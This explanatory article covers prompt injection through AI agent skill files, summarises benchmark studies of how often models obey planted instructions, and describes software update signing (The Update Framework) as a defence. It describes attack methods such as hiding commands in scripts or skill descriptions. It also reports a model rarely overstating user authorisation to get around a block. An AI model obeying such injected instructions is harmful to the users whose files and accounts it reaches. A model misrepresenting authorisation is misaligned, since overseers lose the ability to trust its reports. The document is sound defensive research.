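# How AI agents can trust the instructions they install as new capabilities

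## How an agent gains a capability by reading a document

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which let it run commands, edit files, browse the web or send messages on a user's behalf. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called the runtime, picks out the model's requests to use a tool, carries them out and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are runtimes.

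Agents can now gain new abilities by reading. Someone writes instructions in ordinary language for a job, such as filling in a PDF form, and publishes them in a folder called a skill, perhaps with a few scripts. An agent that has the folder can do the job. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, and public marketplaces list hundreds of thousands of skills.

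Whoever writes a skill's text steers the agent, which often has access to the user's files, passwords and accounts. A user who installs a skill authorises its instructions, but an attacker who alters that skill, or publishes a malicious one under a trusted name, can put unauthorised instructions in the same place. It is not yet settled whether an agent, or the software around it, can tell authorised instructions from unauthorised ones. A similar, older problem is how a computer can know that an update it has downloaded is the one the software's maker meant to send.

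### From the user's request to the agent's action

A model has only its training and its context to work from. The context is the text that the runtime assembles and sends with each request for a reply. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) lists what the context contains in OpenClaw, an open-source agent: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever set the agent up), skill files, the conversation so far, and any files or tool output the agent has read. When the model's reply includes a request to run a command, the runtime runs it, so anything that influences the reply can lead to an action on the user's machine.

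Skills enter the context in stages. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the text of the open standard, requires one file in the folder, called SKILL.md. It opens with a short header that gives a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Below the header come the instructions, in any form the author likes. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Here is a complete skill, adapted from the dice-rolling example in Agent Skills' *Quickstart*:

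```
---
name: roll-dice
description: Rolls a die. Use for requests such as "roll a d6".
---

Run this command, with the number of sides in place of SIDES:

echo $((RANDOM % SIDES + 1))
```

Suppose a user has this folder installed. At the start of a session, the runtime scans its skill folders and puts each skill's name and description into the context, which takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). The user then types "Roll a d20", meaning a twenty-sided die. The model matches the request to the description and loads all of SKILL.md. Following the text, it replaces SIDES with 20 and sends the command to the runtime, which may prompt the user for permission before running it. The command returns a number, and the model reports it.

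Larger skills have a further stage. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill for PDF files whose SKILL.md points to a separate document about forms. Claude, Anthropic's model, opens that document only when the task involves a form. The folder also contains a script that extracts the fields from a form. Claude can run the script without reading it, so only the output enters the context. This saves space, but a model that had read all of SKILL.md would still not know what the script had done.

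Most runtimes let the model decide when to load a skill, according to the Agent Skills guide for developers. Li and colleagues write this decision as a function r(q, m), which equals 1 when the model judges that a skill with name and description m suits the request q, and 0 otherwise. Because the skill's author writes m, the author strongly influences when the skill loads. Once loaded, the skill's text tends to stay in the conversation. The guide recommends keeping skill instructions when a runtime trims the older parts of a long conversation, because an agent that lost them would get worse at its task with no visible error.

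### Installation by prose

Developers have long distributed software through a one-line command that downloads a shell script, a file of commands, and runs it at once. In *The /install.md file* (January 2026), Mintlify, a company that hosts software documentation, objected that these scripts often run to hundreds of lines of conditions and workarounds, which makes malicious behaviour very hard to spot. It proposed that each project publish plain-language installation instructions in a single file called install.md, which users would feed to an agent. In Mintlify's mock example, the agent works out the commands needed to detect the operating system, download the matching program from the project's releases, put it in a certain folder and check that it runs.

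The file was meant to prompt the agent to act as well as inform it. In *install.md*, the company's announcement, Ryaboy described a format with an objective, a test for completion, a to-do list and a closing call headed "EXECUTE NOW". Ryaboy also addressed the objection that this was the old download-and-run command "with extra steps", replying that people can read the file first and have the agent ask before each command, and that bad intent is harder to hide in prose than in a script. Ryaboy granted that users should still take such files only from sources they trust.

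That answer is only partly right. The command that Mintlify suggested sends the file from the web straight to the agent, so a user who just runs it reads no more than before. A user who does read the file sees its aims, but the agent chooses the actual commands later, and they may differ between machines. Mintlify presents this flexibility as the advantage of prose over a script that runs identically for everyone. Reading the file also doesn't make the downloaded program any easier to inspect. Users can check the exact commands if they approve each one before it runs, but that step is optional.

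Mintlify deprecated install.md on 21 January 2026, days after announcing it. Ryaboy attributed the decision to low adoption and the greater momentum behind skills. Every documentation site that Mintlify hosts now offers a skill.md file, which covers both installing and using a product. Mintlify regenerates the file whenever the documentation changes. Ryaboy considers this a benefit because agents get current information, but the site may also serve different text a week after a user reviewed the file and installed it.

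### What earlier mechanisms fixed in advance

Skills are the third major attempt to extend language models in this way, and Li and colleagues compare them with the first two. ChatGPT plugins, which launched in 2023 and are unrelated to the packages now called plugins, required a manifest, a machine-readable list of every operation and the type of each parameter. The model could call only the listed operations. The code ran on the provider's servers, users enabled plugins separately for each conversation, and every plugin had to pass a review before it appeared in the store. Few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

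Before Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate pieces of software. With MCP, each application and each tool needs to support only the shared protocol. A tool sits behind a server program that lists its operations, again with typed parameters, and any compliant agent can call them. This keeps some of the discipline of the manifest, but each operation also comes with a prose description for the model to read, results return as text, and a server on the user's own machine may access files that its list doesn't mention.

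Because skills don't use the typed list, anyone who can write clear instructions can make a skill, but little about what it does is settled before it runs. The table summarizes the comparison by Li and colleagues.

| | ChatGPT plugins | MCP | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | List of typed operations | Typed operations with prose descriptions | Free prose |
| Data and instructions | Separate | Partly separate | No separation |
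| What the author must declare | Every operation, and the list binds | The tools, but not the server's own use of files or network | A name and a description |
| Approval | Per conversation | At installation; later prompts depend on the client | Once, for all later sessions and versions |
| Where code runs | Provider's servers | Remote server or user's machine | Managed environment or user's machine |
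| Review before publication | Mandatory | None required | None required by the major marketplaces |
| Expertise an author needs | High | Medium | Low |

Li and colleagues rate the old plugins as safe by design on each of the first four rows, and skills as exposed on all four. This slightly overstates the safety of plugins. A binding list limits what a misled model can do, but text in a result can still mislead the model into misusing an operation on the list. Skills are still much less safe because they have no such list.

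Li and colleagues point out that skills have no separate channels for instructions and data. The skill author's instructions and any documents the agent reads while following them reach the model as the same kind of text. An old kind of attack on websites exploited a similar weakness, in which text that a visitor typed into a form became part of the command that the site sent to its database. The remedy was to send the command and the visitor's text through separate channels, so that the database could never treat the text as a command, whatever it contained. The developers' guide from Agent Skills suggests wrapping skill text in tags so that the model can tell it from the rest of the conversation, but this works only as well as the model uses the tags, which has to be tested.

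### The authority of an approved skill

Li and colleagues describe a skill's authority with two sets of actions. *A* contains every action open to the agent, including file operations, network calls and running programs. *D* contains the actions that the skill declares in its description and any optional header fields. The user approves *D*, but nothing in the standard confines the skill to it, so the user in effect grants *A*. For the dice skill, *D* is one harmless command, while *A* may include reading every document in the user's home folder. They add that the approval lasts into later sessions and attaches to the skill's identity instead of its text, so a skill that changes after installation stays approved.

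This is the minimum that the standard allows, and runtimes add different amounts to it. In Claude Code, an optional header field, "allowed-tools", lets the listed tools run without asking the user, while every other tool remains available under the user's ordinary permission settings, as Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains. The field therefore doesn't limit which tools the agent can use, although Li and colleagues treat it as a way for skill authors to declare a narrower *D*. The permission lapses when the user sends the next message, though the skill's instructions stay in the context for the rest of the session. If the skill came with a project folder, the permission takes effect only after the user has agreed to trust that folder. The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building other agents, ignores the field, according to Anthropic's *Agent Skills in the SDK*. Developers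 can choose which skills the model sees there, but that setting is "a context filter, not a sandbox", and the agent can still reach the files of a hidden skill on disk.

Many agents ask the user for a single lasting approval, but Gemini CLI asks more often. According to Google's *Managing Agent Skills*, the user confirms the source when installing a skill from a remote address and gives permission again every time a skill activates. These prompts keep a skill from activating unnoticed, but the user still has to guess what the agent will do once it has the instructions.

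Codex relies more on limits outside the model. On a user's own computer, OpenAI has the operating system block network access by default and restrict writing to the folder in use, so a misled model would have trouble sending anything out. OpenClaw restricts skills much less. It loads them as trusted instructions, and Suwansathit and colleagues found that tool calls outside its sandbox run directly on the user's machine with full access to files and processes. The same SKILL.md can be close to harmless under one runtime and dangerous under another. Li and colleagues note that users cannot easily check whether a sandbox is tight enough, because no skill has to state what it needs.

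### Checking the file and obeying the text

In a prompt injection attack, someone with no authority over an agent places instructions in text the agent reads, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows them. For example, a web page that an agent is summarising might contain an instruction addressed to the agent. Such an instruction is out of place in a web page, but it is harder to spot in a skill because the rest of the skill is instructions too. Attackers have already uploaded many malicious skills to public registries.

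Software distributors have older tools for checking what they deliver. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone changes the file. A pin is a record of the only hash or version that an installer will accept. A signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can make, and it shows that the holder approved the file's exact contents. The skills standard's header has no dedicated field for a hash or a signature.

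In April 2026, GitHub introduced hashes and pins for skills with the command "gh skill" (GitHub, 2026). When it installs a skill, the command writes a hash of the skill's source folder into the header of SKILL.md. When the user checks for updates, it compares that hash with the one in the publisher's repository, so it detects changes made without a new version number. Users can pin a skill to a chosen release or an exact state of the repository, and updates then skip it. Publishers can also lock their releases so that even an administrator cannot alter them later. These checks matter because runtimes such as Claude Code and Codex pick up edited skills automatically, as OpenAI's *Agent Skills* states for Codex. Li and colleagues add that some curated registries now sign skills too, though nobody has to use them.

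All of these tools work on a skill's bytes and don't check whether its instructions are safe, so a user who pins a malicious skill will get the same malicious skill every time. GitHub warns that it does not verify skills and that they may contain prompt injections, hidden instructions or malicious scripts.

An agent fetches a skill in order to follow its instructions, which conflicts with the usual advice against prompt injection, that an agent should treat fetched text as information and never as orders. In the simplest design, the model opens SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool and receives the instructions as a tool result, like the contents of any other downloaded document. In an audit published on skills.sh (2026), a directory of skills, the security company Snyk flagged one skill because its setup let the agent download another skill from a web address and apply it, which would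 allow untrusted content to alter the agent's behaviour. The warning is correct, but it would fit almost any skill that an agent installs from the internet, and a rule strict enough to prevent the risk would rule out skills altogether. Whether an instruction is authorised depends on who wrote it and whether the user chose to trust that person for the task. The model cannot tell this from the text alone, because an attacker can copy every word of a genuine skill, including any statement about where it came from.

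## Tests of whether models can tell authorised from injected instructions

A model can learn to ignore any command in a web page that a user asks it to summarise. To apply this rule, it only has to identify the text as coming from a web page.

The rule doesn't work for a skill, because some of its commands have the user's authority. The model can't verify from the text who wrote a command, so it has to judge whether the command fits the user's purpose. Deleting the user's photographs plainly has nothing to do with formatting slides, but saving a copy of the slides to a company server might be part of the job, depending on facts about the company that the skill may not mention.

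Sometimes a model can't judge whether an instruction is authorised. Suppose two firms use the same presentation skill, and both copies contain a line telling the agent to copy every edited file to a certain server. The IT department added the line in one firm, and an attacker added it in the other. If the model sees the same context in both firms, it has the same probability *p* of obeying the line. It therefore obeys the attacker with probability *p* and disobeys the IT department with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1 however capable the model is. Training can trade one error for the other, but reducing both requires a difference in the context, such as a list of servers that the firm has approved.

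Most attacks leave the model more to go on than this, so it takes experiments to find out how well models do in practice.

### Separating instructions from data

Developers have two main ways of teaching a model to ignore commands in data, and both run into trouble with skills.

An instruction hierarchy ranks the text in a model's context by source. In the version that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, the developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's messages, then tool results such as web pages and files. The model is trained on many conflicts between the ranks so that it learns to follow the higher-ranked instruction. It can still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. The method is stricter with tool results, which it assumes contain no instructions at all, as Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out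 in *Skill-Inject* (2026).

Structured queries keep the request and the data in separate parts of the model's input. In StruQ, one such system, the program marks the parts with reserved separators and strips any copies of them from the data, so an attacker can't make data look like a request. The developers also train the model on examples with commands planted in the data, where the correct answer carries out the request and ignores the planted commands. Databases are protected from injection attacks in a similar way, except that the database enforces the separation, which a model has only learned to follow.

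Li and colleagues argue that neither method can apply to skills, because a malicious SKILL.md is already in the layer that both methods treat as trusted. Schmotz and colleagues agree, arguing that these defences look for instructions where there shouldn't be any.

Strictly applied, an instruction hierarchy would give the lowest priority to a SKILL.md file that arrives as a tool result. The skill can't work at that priority, but a developer who raises the file's priority also raises the priority of anything an attacker has added to it.

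Still, Li and colleagues go too far in ruling out the hierarchy altogether. If a company's standing instructions forbid sending files to outside servers, a model that respects the hierarchy has a reason to refuse a skill's instruction to send them. The hierarchy fails when no higher-ranked instruction covers the request, which must be common, since nobody writes a rule against every misuse of a skill. Schmotz and colleagues tested models with and without such rules.

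### The Skill-Inject experiments

Skill-Inject is a set of 202 tests built on 23 skills for work such as editing documents, machine learning, payments and health care. Each test pairs an ordinary task with a skill containing an added instruction. Of the 71 added instructions, 30 are "obvious" ones that an agent should never carry out, such as wiping the disk or encrypting the user's documents for ransom. The other 41 are "contextual", such as backing up edited files to a particular server, which could be good practice or theft.

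The team tested twelve models, each in its maker's own runtime: five from OpenAI in Codex, three from Anthropic in Claude Code and four from Google in Gemini CLI. The newest were from the generation of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and all three companies have released several models since.

Without a policy, most models carried out contextual instructions in more than 50% of tests. The rate was 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 79% for Gemini 3 Flash. As the researchers acknowledge, an agent that makes a backup because its user's skill calls for one may be doing its job, so these cases aren't clear failures.

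The researchers then removed the ambiguity by adding a policy to the system prompt that either approved or prohibited the action, leaving the skill unchanged. Averaged over GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Opus 4.5, the agents carried out the instruction 46.8% of the time with no policy, 26.1% when the policy prohibited it and 43.1% when the policy approved it, a difference of 17 points between the two policies. A model that could perfectly tell authorised instructions from injected ones would carry out the instruction close to 0% of the time under the prohibition and close to 100% under the approval.

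The agents were slightly less willing to act when a policy approved the action than when none mentioned it. Perhaps any mention of security made them warier, and some runs may have failed for unrelated reasons. Some prohibitions also left more to the model's judgement than others. In the backup example, the policy forbade transfers to unapproved destinations without listing the approved ones. Even so, the policy should have helped the models tell whether an instruction was authorised, and it came from a source the attacker couldn't write to, but the models made poor use of it.

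The obvious instructions should have been much easier, because a model can reject them for their content without knowing who wrote them. The table gives Schmotz and colleagues' results for eight models. In the second column, an attack counts as successful if it worked at least once over several attempts that varied the skill, the line where the instruction appeared and the user's task.

| Model | Success in a single attempt | Success in at least one of several attempts |
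|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |

The two columns use different sets of attacks and different judging models, so small differences between them mean little. Results vary widely between models, though, and more capable models aren't consistently better. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, did best of all the models in single attempts, while the larger Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the injected instructions nearly half the time.

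An instruction's placement also affected whether the model obeyed it. When the researchers tried each obvious instruction on five different lines of the same file, Sonnet 4.5 obeyed 66.7% of them at least once. Five tries would raise the figure somewhat even if placement had no effect, but they conclude that position drives most of the variation and that changing the user's task makes no significant difference. A model that firmly understood why it should refuse to destroy files would refuse whichever line the order was on.

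Attacks succeeded more often when attackers moved the harmful part from SKILL.md into a script. The success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual attacks and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones. In many cases the agent ran the script without opening it, which the skill format allows.

Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could also write one sentence in the description in the skill's header, which is the most worrying result for any defence based on purpose. With no policy, the success rate rose from 46.8% to 64.5%. Under a prohibition, it rose from 26.1% to 43.7%, which cancelled most of the prohibition's effect. The description tells the model what the skill is for, so an attacker who controls it can make a harmful step look like part of the job.

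Schmotz and colleagues also asked language models to review the skills before installation. The models passed between 88% and 99% of clean skills and caught most of the tampered ones. But most of them still rejected a skill when a policy had authorised the added instruction. The exceptions were the Gemini models and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

Specialised detectors have a related weakness. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve of them on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The best tool made for skills caught 98.4% of those with malicious code but did far worse on those with malicious instructions. Among the tools made for other jobs, such as scanning software packages or blocking ordinary prompt injection, the one with the most false alarms flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

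### A larger test on two coding agents

*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers more attacks on fewer agents. The researchers took 471 real attack commands from a public library that security teams use for testing. Six language models each wrote an innocent-sounding description of every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a required setup step, alongside some ordinary skills. The researchers put the files into software projects and asked two agents to build a simple web app there, with every action approved in advance and a limit of 120 seconds.

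Google's Gemini CLI, running gemini-3-flash, went along with the attack in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs. Qwen Code, an open-source agent from Alibaba running qwen3-coder-plus, did so in 71.6% to 74.0%. The lower figure in each range counts the runs identified by a majority vote of three judging models, and the higher figure adds runs in which the agent had clearly committed to the attack but the vote missed it. Which model had written the description made little difference to these rates.

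These figures count an agent as compromised if it said it would run the command. Yang and colleagues could confirm that the command had executed in only one of 5,629 completed runs. They attribute this to the time limit and a restrictive sandbox, which tended to stop the agent after it had announced its plan. That explanation is plausible, and an agent that decides to comply has already failed to distinguish an injected instruction from an authorised one. But the figures don't measure the share of machines that an attacker would have taken over.

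The Qwen figure is also less certain than the Gemini one. One judging model put Qwen's rate at 22.4% and another at 94.8%, because Qwen often mentioned the setup step and then moved on without saying whether it would run it. To check the judges' vote, one of the researchers labelled 240 runs without seeing the judges' answers, mostly runs on which the judges had disagreed. These labels gave an estimate of 70.9% for Qwen, plus or minus about five points, and 95.5% for Gemini.

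The user's request probably raised the rates, because it told the agent to read everything in the project, look over the available skills and carry out the necessary steps. Running a step that a file listed as necessary was therefore close to what the user had asked for. Every setup command in the test was an attack, so the results don't show whether an agent trusts too much or runs any setup step it finds.

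The agents didn't comply in 843 runs, but they recognised the command as dangerous in only 112 of those, or 2% of all runs. In most of the others, the agent never mentioned the step, or mentioned it and continued with the app without carrying it out. An attacker could get the command run in many of these cases just by making the step harder to overlook.

### Judging by the user's purpose

A good reply to this is that people deal with the same problem without separate channels. An employee who finds an odd order in the office manual asks whether it makes sense for the job, and usually judges correctly without tracing who wrote the page. Training could teach models to do the same by rewarding them for weighing each request against the user's goal, and it would be useful even if they sometimes made mistakes.

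Yang and colleagues found traces of an ability to tell authorised from injected instructions. In 74 runs, Qwen Code refused the setup step because it was unrelated to building a web app, without calling it dangerous. Gemini CLI never did this. Qwen also complied with only 38.5% of the commands for sending data out of the machine, compared with 87.2% of those for gaining initial access, which look more like routine administration. The 74 refusals were under 3% of Qwen's runs, so the ability was weak, and the 38.5% is based on only about 65 runs. But these agents ran on models that their makers have since surpassed.

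Newer models resist ordinary prompt injection much better. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of browser agents without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, which was not then on sale. Extra safeguards around Opus 4.8 reduced its rate to 0.5%. For coding tests in which the attacker could adapt over 200 attempts, Digital Applied (2026) reports attack success rates of 2.09% against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against the model Anthropic released in June 2026 as Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

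OpenAI's figures are also low. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, commands hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool results succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time in August 2026. Attacks typed in directly by a model that OpenAI had trained for the purpose succeeded about 0.05% of the time. In September, OpenAI published the system card for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

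Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for instructions injected into fetched content. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors on 9 November. The rates from Skill-Inject and from Yang and colleagues therefore describe earlier models, and today's models may well do better on the same tests.

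How much better is hard to infer from the system cards, because most of their figures come from cases where the general rule still works. A model can do very well on hostile web pages by learning not to follow instructions found in web pages, but that lesson doesn't transfer to skills. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test of ordinary injection. Its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5, had carried out 15.9% of the obvious attacks in Skill-Inject. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only a hint, because the tests differ in more than where the attacker put the instruction.

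The same report shows how much the setting matters. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. An attacker who publishes a skill gets another attempt each time someone installs it. If an attack works 0.5% of the time and 100,000 agents each encounter it once, it succeeds against about 500 of them.

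The September system card also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. Anthropic measured this in a broad audit of the model's behaviour, mostly with misuse by people in mind, but the result bears more directly on skills than the injection scores do, because a skill is an easy place to put such a claim. Anthropic's monitoring of its own use of the model also caught rare cases in which it tried to get around a block by overstating what the user had authorised. So a model can get better at ignoring commands in data while getting slightly worse at judging who has authorised what.

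Training is most promising as a defence against injected instructions that are obviously harmful or irrelevant to the task. There seems to be no reason in principle why models couldn't learn to refuse nearly all of these, and the failures in Skill-Inject were failures of training. Training is much less promising when an instruction fits the task and would be fine if the right person had written it, because the model then needs information that isn't in the skill.

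### Whether a complete solution is possible

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to eliminate even ordinary prompt injection the way they can eliminate injection attacks on databases, because a model enforces no boundary between instructions and data. It advised them to design systems that limit the harm a misled model can do. The same month, OpenAI wrote about the agent in its Atlas browser that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people. Both statements predate the best scores above, but those scores don't contradict them, because attacks can succeed less often without being eliminated.

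Schmotz and colleagues conclude that larger models and input filters won't by themselves solve the problem of injected instructions in skills. They want agents to treat skills as untrusted by default, with narrow permissions and a separate authorisation for any action that affects the outside world. Li and colleagues argue that a complete defence would need a formal statement of what each skill is supposed to do, so that software could check the skill's instructions against it. No such statement exists, and it would be hard to write one for instructions in free prose.

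Anthropic advises users to install skills only from sources they trust. This is sensible, but it leaves users to check who wrote a skill and whether anyone has changed it since.

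## The Update Framework and the attacks it was built to survive

Package managers have to make both these checks for ordinary software. A package manager is a program that downloads, installs and updates other programs, usually with full control of the computer. On Linux, it often downloads from a mirror, which is a copy of the publisher's server that an outside volunteer or company runs.

*A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) studied ten package managers and found that a hostile mirror could attack all of them, including the seven that checked signatures. Setting up a mirror was easy. According to the University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers*, the researchers invented an administrator and a company, rented a server and applied to five Linux distributions. All five accepted the server as an official mirror, and thousands of computers contacted it, including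 military and government ones.

Signatures gave little protection because they didn't expire. A mirror could serve last year's package list with its genuine signature. The client (the software on the user's computer that fetches updates) would then install programs with flaws that had since become public.

Cappos, Samuel and others began work on The Update Framework (TUF) in late 2009. It is a set of signed files, with rules for checking them, that the makers of any updater can adopt. Its designers took some ideas from Thandy, the updater for the Tor anonymity software. They planned for an attacker much stronger than a hostile mirror.

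### An attacker who already has a key

The attacker in the 2008 study had no signing key. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) assumed in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* that the attacker has at least one key the client trusts and can also answer the client's requests. The attacker succeeds if the client installs, or keeps, anything other than the newest version of the software. An attacker who withholds updates also wants the client not to notice. The researchers treated the power to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key, because a client can't tell the two apart.

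Two break-ins in August 2008 suggested that this assumption was realistic. *Update and Report on Fedora August 2008 Intrusion* (Frields, 2009) gives the final account of the one at Fedora, a Linux distribution. An intruder logged in with an administrator's private key, copied from a computer outside the project. The intruder could reach the machine that held the key for signing Fedora's packages, but a passphrase protected that key. The intruder then installed an altered packaging tool that could have captured the passphrase. Nineteen minutes later, a scheduled job failed and alerted the administrators before anyone had used the tool to sign a package. Frields concluded that the intruder never got the passphrase.

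Fedora replaced the key anyway. In *Infrastructure report, 2008-08-22 UTC 1200*, Frields (2008) called this a precaution, since Fedora's packages reach users through many outside mirrors. But Samuel and colleagues point out that Fedora delivered the new key in a package signed with the old one. If the intruder had held the old key, users would have had no good reason to trust the new one.

The intruder at Red Hat, a company that sells a version of Linux, got further. Red Hat's *OpenSSH blacklist script* reports that the intruder obtained valid signatures on a small number of packages containing altered copies of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Red Hat believed that the signing key never left its custom hardware, but it had no secure way to revoke the signatures. It issued newer packages and a script that customers could run to look for the bad ones. OpenCVE's *CVE-2008-3844*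 (2008) records that the altered packages never went out through Red Hat's official channels, and that nobody knew of any unofficial distribution as of 27 August.

### Content, timeliness and repository state

Samuel and colleagues identify three things an updater must authenticate: the content of each update, its timeliness, and the state of the repository, meaning the set of files the publisher offers at a given moment. Most updaters they examined protected content in some way, but those that used signed files relied on a single key. None used signed files to ensure that information about available updates was recent.

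The Update Framework's *Security*, a page from the project, lists ten attacks on updaters. Six of them matter most for skills:

- **Arbitrary installation:** the attacker answers a download request with any file at all, and the client installs it.
- **Wrong software:** the attacker sends an authentic file that isn't the one the client wanted. A client that checks only the signature accepts it.
- **Rollback:** the attacker presents an older, authentic version as if it were current.
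- **Freeze:** the attacker repeats old answers so that the client never learns of newer versions.
- **Mix-and-match:** the attacker presents authentic files in a combination that never existed together in the repository, such as a new program with an old, flawed library.
- **Key compromise:** the attacker gains a signing key, or the power to have files signed with it.

Key compromise is the most serious of these where one key signs everything, because the attacker can then carry out all the others.

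### Four roles with separate keys

TUF divides the work of signing among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own file.

The targets role signs a list of the files that clients may install, with each file's name, length and hash. This prevents arbitrary installation, because a substituted file has a different hash. It also prevents the wrong-software attack, because the client looks up the hash under the name of the program it wants. The targets role can delegate parts of its list, for example by letting each development team sign only for its own packages.

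The snapshot role signs a list of the current version numbers of all targets files, including delegated ones. A client can therefore tell whether the files it has received belong together, which prevents mix-and-match attacks.

The timestamp role signs a very short file that identifies the current snapshot. The publisher signs a new one often, perhaps daily, even when nothing else has changed. Each timestamp soon expires, so a client that stops receiving new ones can tell that something is wrong, which limits how long a freeze attack can go unnoticed.

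The root role signs a list of the keys that clients should accept for all four roles, including its own. The root keys are the most valuable to an attacker, so the publisher should keep them offline and use them rarely. The timestamp key has to be online, because a program uses it constantly, but an attacker who steals it gains little.

Version numbers prevent rollback attacks. Each of these files has a version number that increases with every change, and a client rejects any file with a lower number than the copy it already trusts.

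A role can also have several keys and require signatures from a minimum number of them, called the threshold. With a threshold of *t* out of *n* keys, an attacker who has stolen *t* − 1 of them still can't sign for the role. Suppose a role requires three of five keys, and each key has a 10% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker gets at least three is

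10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or just under 1%, compared with 10% for a single key. The publisher can also lose two keys and carry on. The calculation depends on independence, though. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation may end up storing its keys together, in which case they protect it no better than one key.

At Sigstore, a project that provides software signing tools, five people each hold a hardware key, and three of them must sign for the root and targets roles. Online keys sign the snapshots and timestamps.

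### One update and four attacks

A hypothetical photo viewer depends on an image library. Separate teams maintain them, and each team signs its own delegated targets file. The client last updated on 3 June 2026 and checks again on 10 June. Between those dates, the teams released viewer 3.2 and library 1.8 together. The new library fixes a security flaw in 1.7.

| File | Signatures needed | Client's copy from 3 June | Repository on 10 June | Expiry of the repository's copy |
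|---|---|---|---|---|
| root.json | 3 of 5 | Version 4 | Version 4 | 1 January 2028 |
| targets.json | 3 of 5 | Version 12 | Version 12 | 1 January 2027 |
| viewer.json | 3 of 5 | Version 29 (viewer 3.1) | Version 30 (viewer 3.2) | 1 December 2026 |
| library.json | 3 of 5 | Version 17 (library 1.7) | Version 18 (library 1.8) | 1 December 2026 |
| snapshot.json | 1 of 1 | Version 74 | Version 75 | 17 June 2026 |
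| timestamp.json | 1 of 1 | Version 203 | Version 210 | 12 June 2026 |

The Update Framework's specification sets out the client's checks in order. The client first looks for version 5 of root.json, finds none and confirms that version 4 has not expired. It then downloads the timestamp and checks its signature, version and expiry date. The timestamp gives the hash and version of snapshot 75, so the client downloads that file and checks that both match. The snapshot lists version 30 of viewer.json and version 18 of library.json. The client fetches them, counts the signatures and checks the expiry dates. Finally, it downloads the viewer and the library, stopping if either exceeds its listed length, and checks that their hashes match before the updater can use them.

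**Rollback.** An attacker wants the client to install viewer 3.0, which has a known flaw, and serves a complete set of genuine files from 11 May, including timestamp 180 and snapshot 70. All the signatures are valid, but the client has already accepted timestamp 203, so it rejects 180 and reports a possible rollback. If the attacker had stolen the timestamp key, they could sign a timestamp 211 that points to snapshot 70, but the client would reject this too because it has already seen snapshot 74.

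A new client has no earlier version numbers to compare against, so it relies on the expiry date and would reject timestamp 180, which expired on 13 May. The expiry check matters because Cappos and colleagues found that most package managers already refused to downgrade an installed program, so rollbacks worked only when users installed something new.

In a **freeze attack**, the attacker keeps sending timestamp 203, which the publisher signed on 3 June and which expires on 5 June. On 4 June the client cannot detect the attack, because the publisher might have released nothing new. By 10 June the timestamp has expired, and the client should report a possible freeze.

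Under the specification's steps, a client stops without an error if a timestamp has the same version as the stored one, and this step comes before the expiry check. A client that followed the steps mechanically could therefore mistake endless copies of timestamp 203 for a period without updates. To detect the freeze, it also has to apply the specification's general rule against trusting expired files to its stored copy. The client needs a correct clock as well, since an attacker who can set the clock back can make an old timestamp look current.

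In a **mix-and-match** attack, the attacker passes on everything from 10 June except library.json, and sends version 17 instead of version 18. If the client accepted it, it would install the new viewer with the flawed library. Version 17 has three valid signatures, hasn't expired, and is no older than the copy the client already has. But snapshot 75 lists version 18, so the client rejects version 17.

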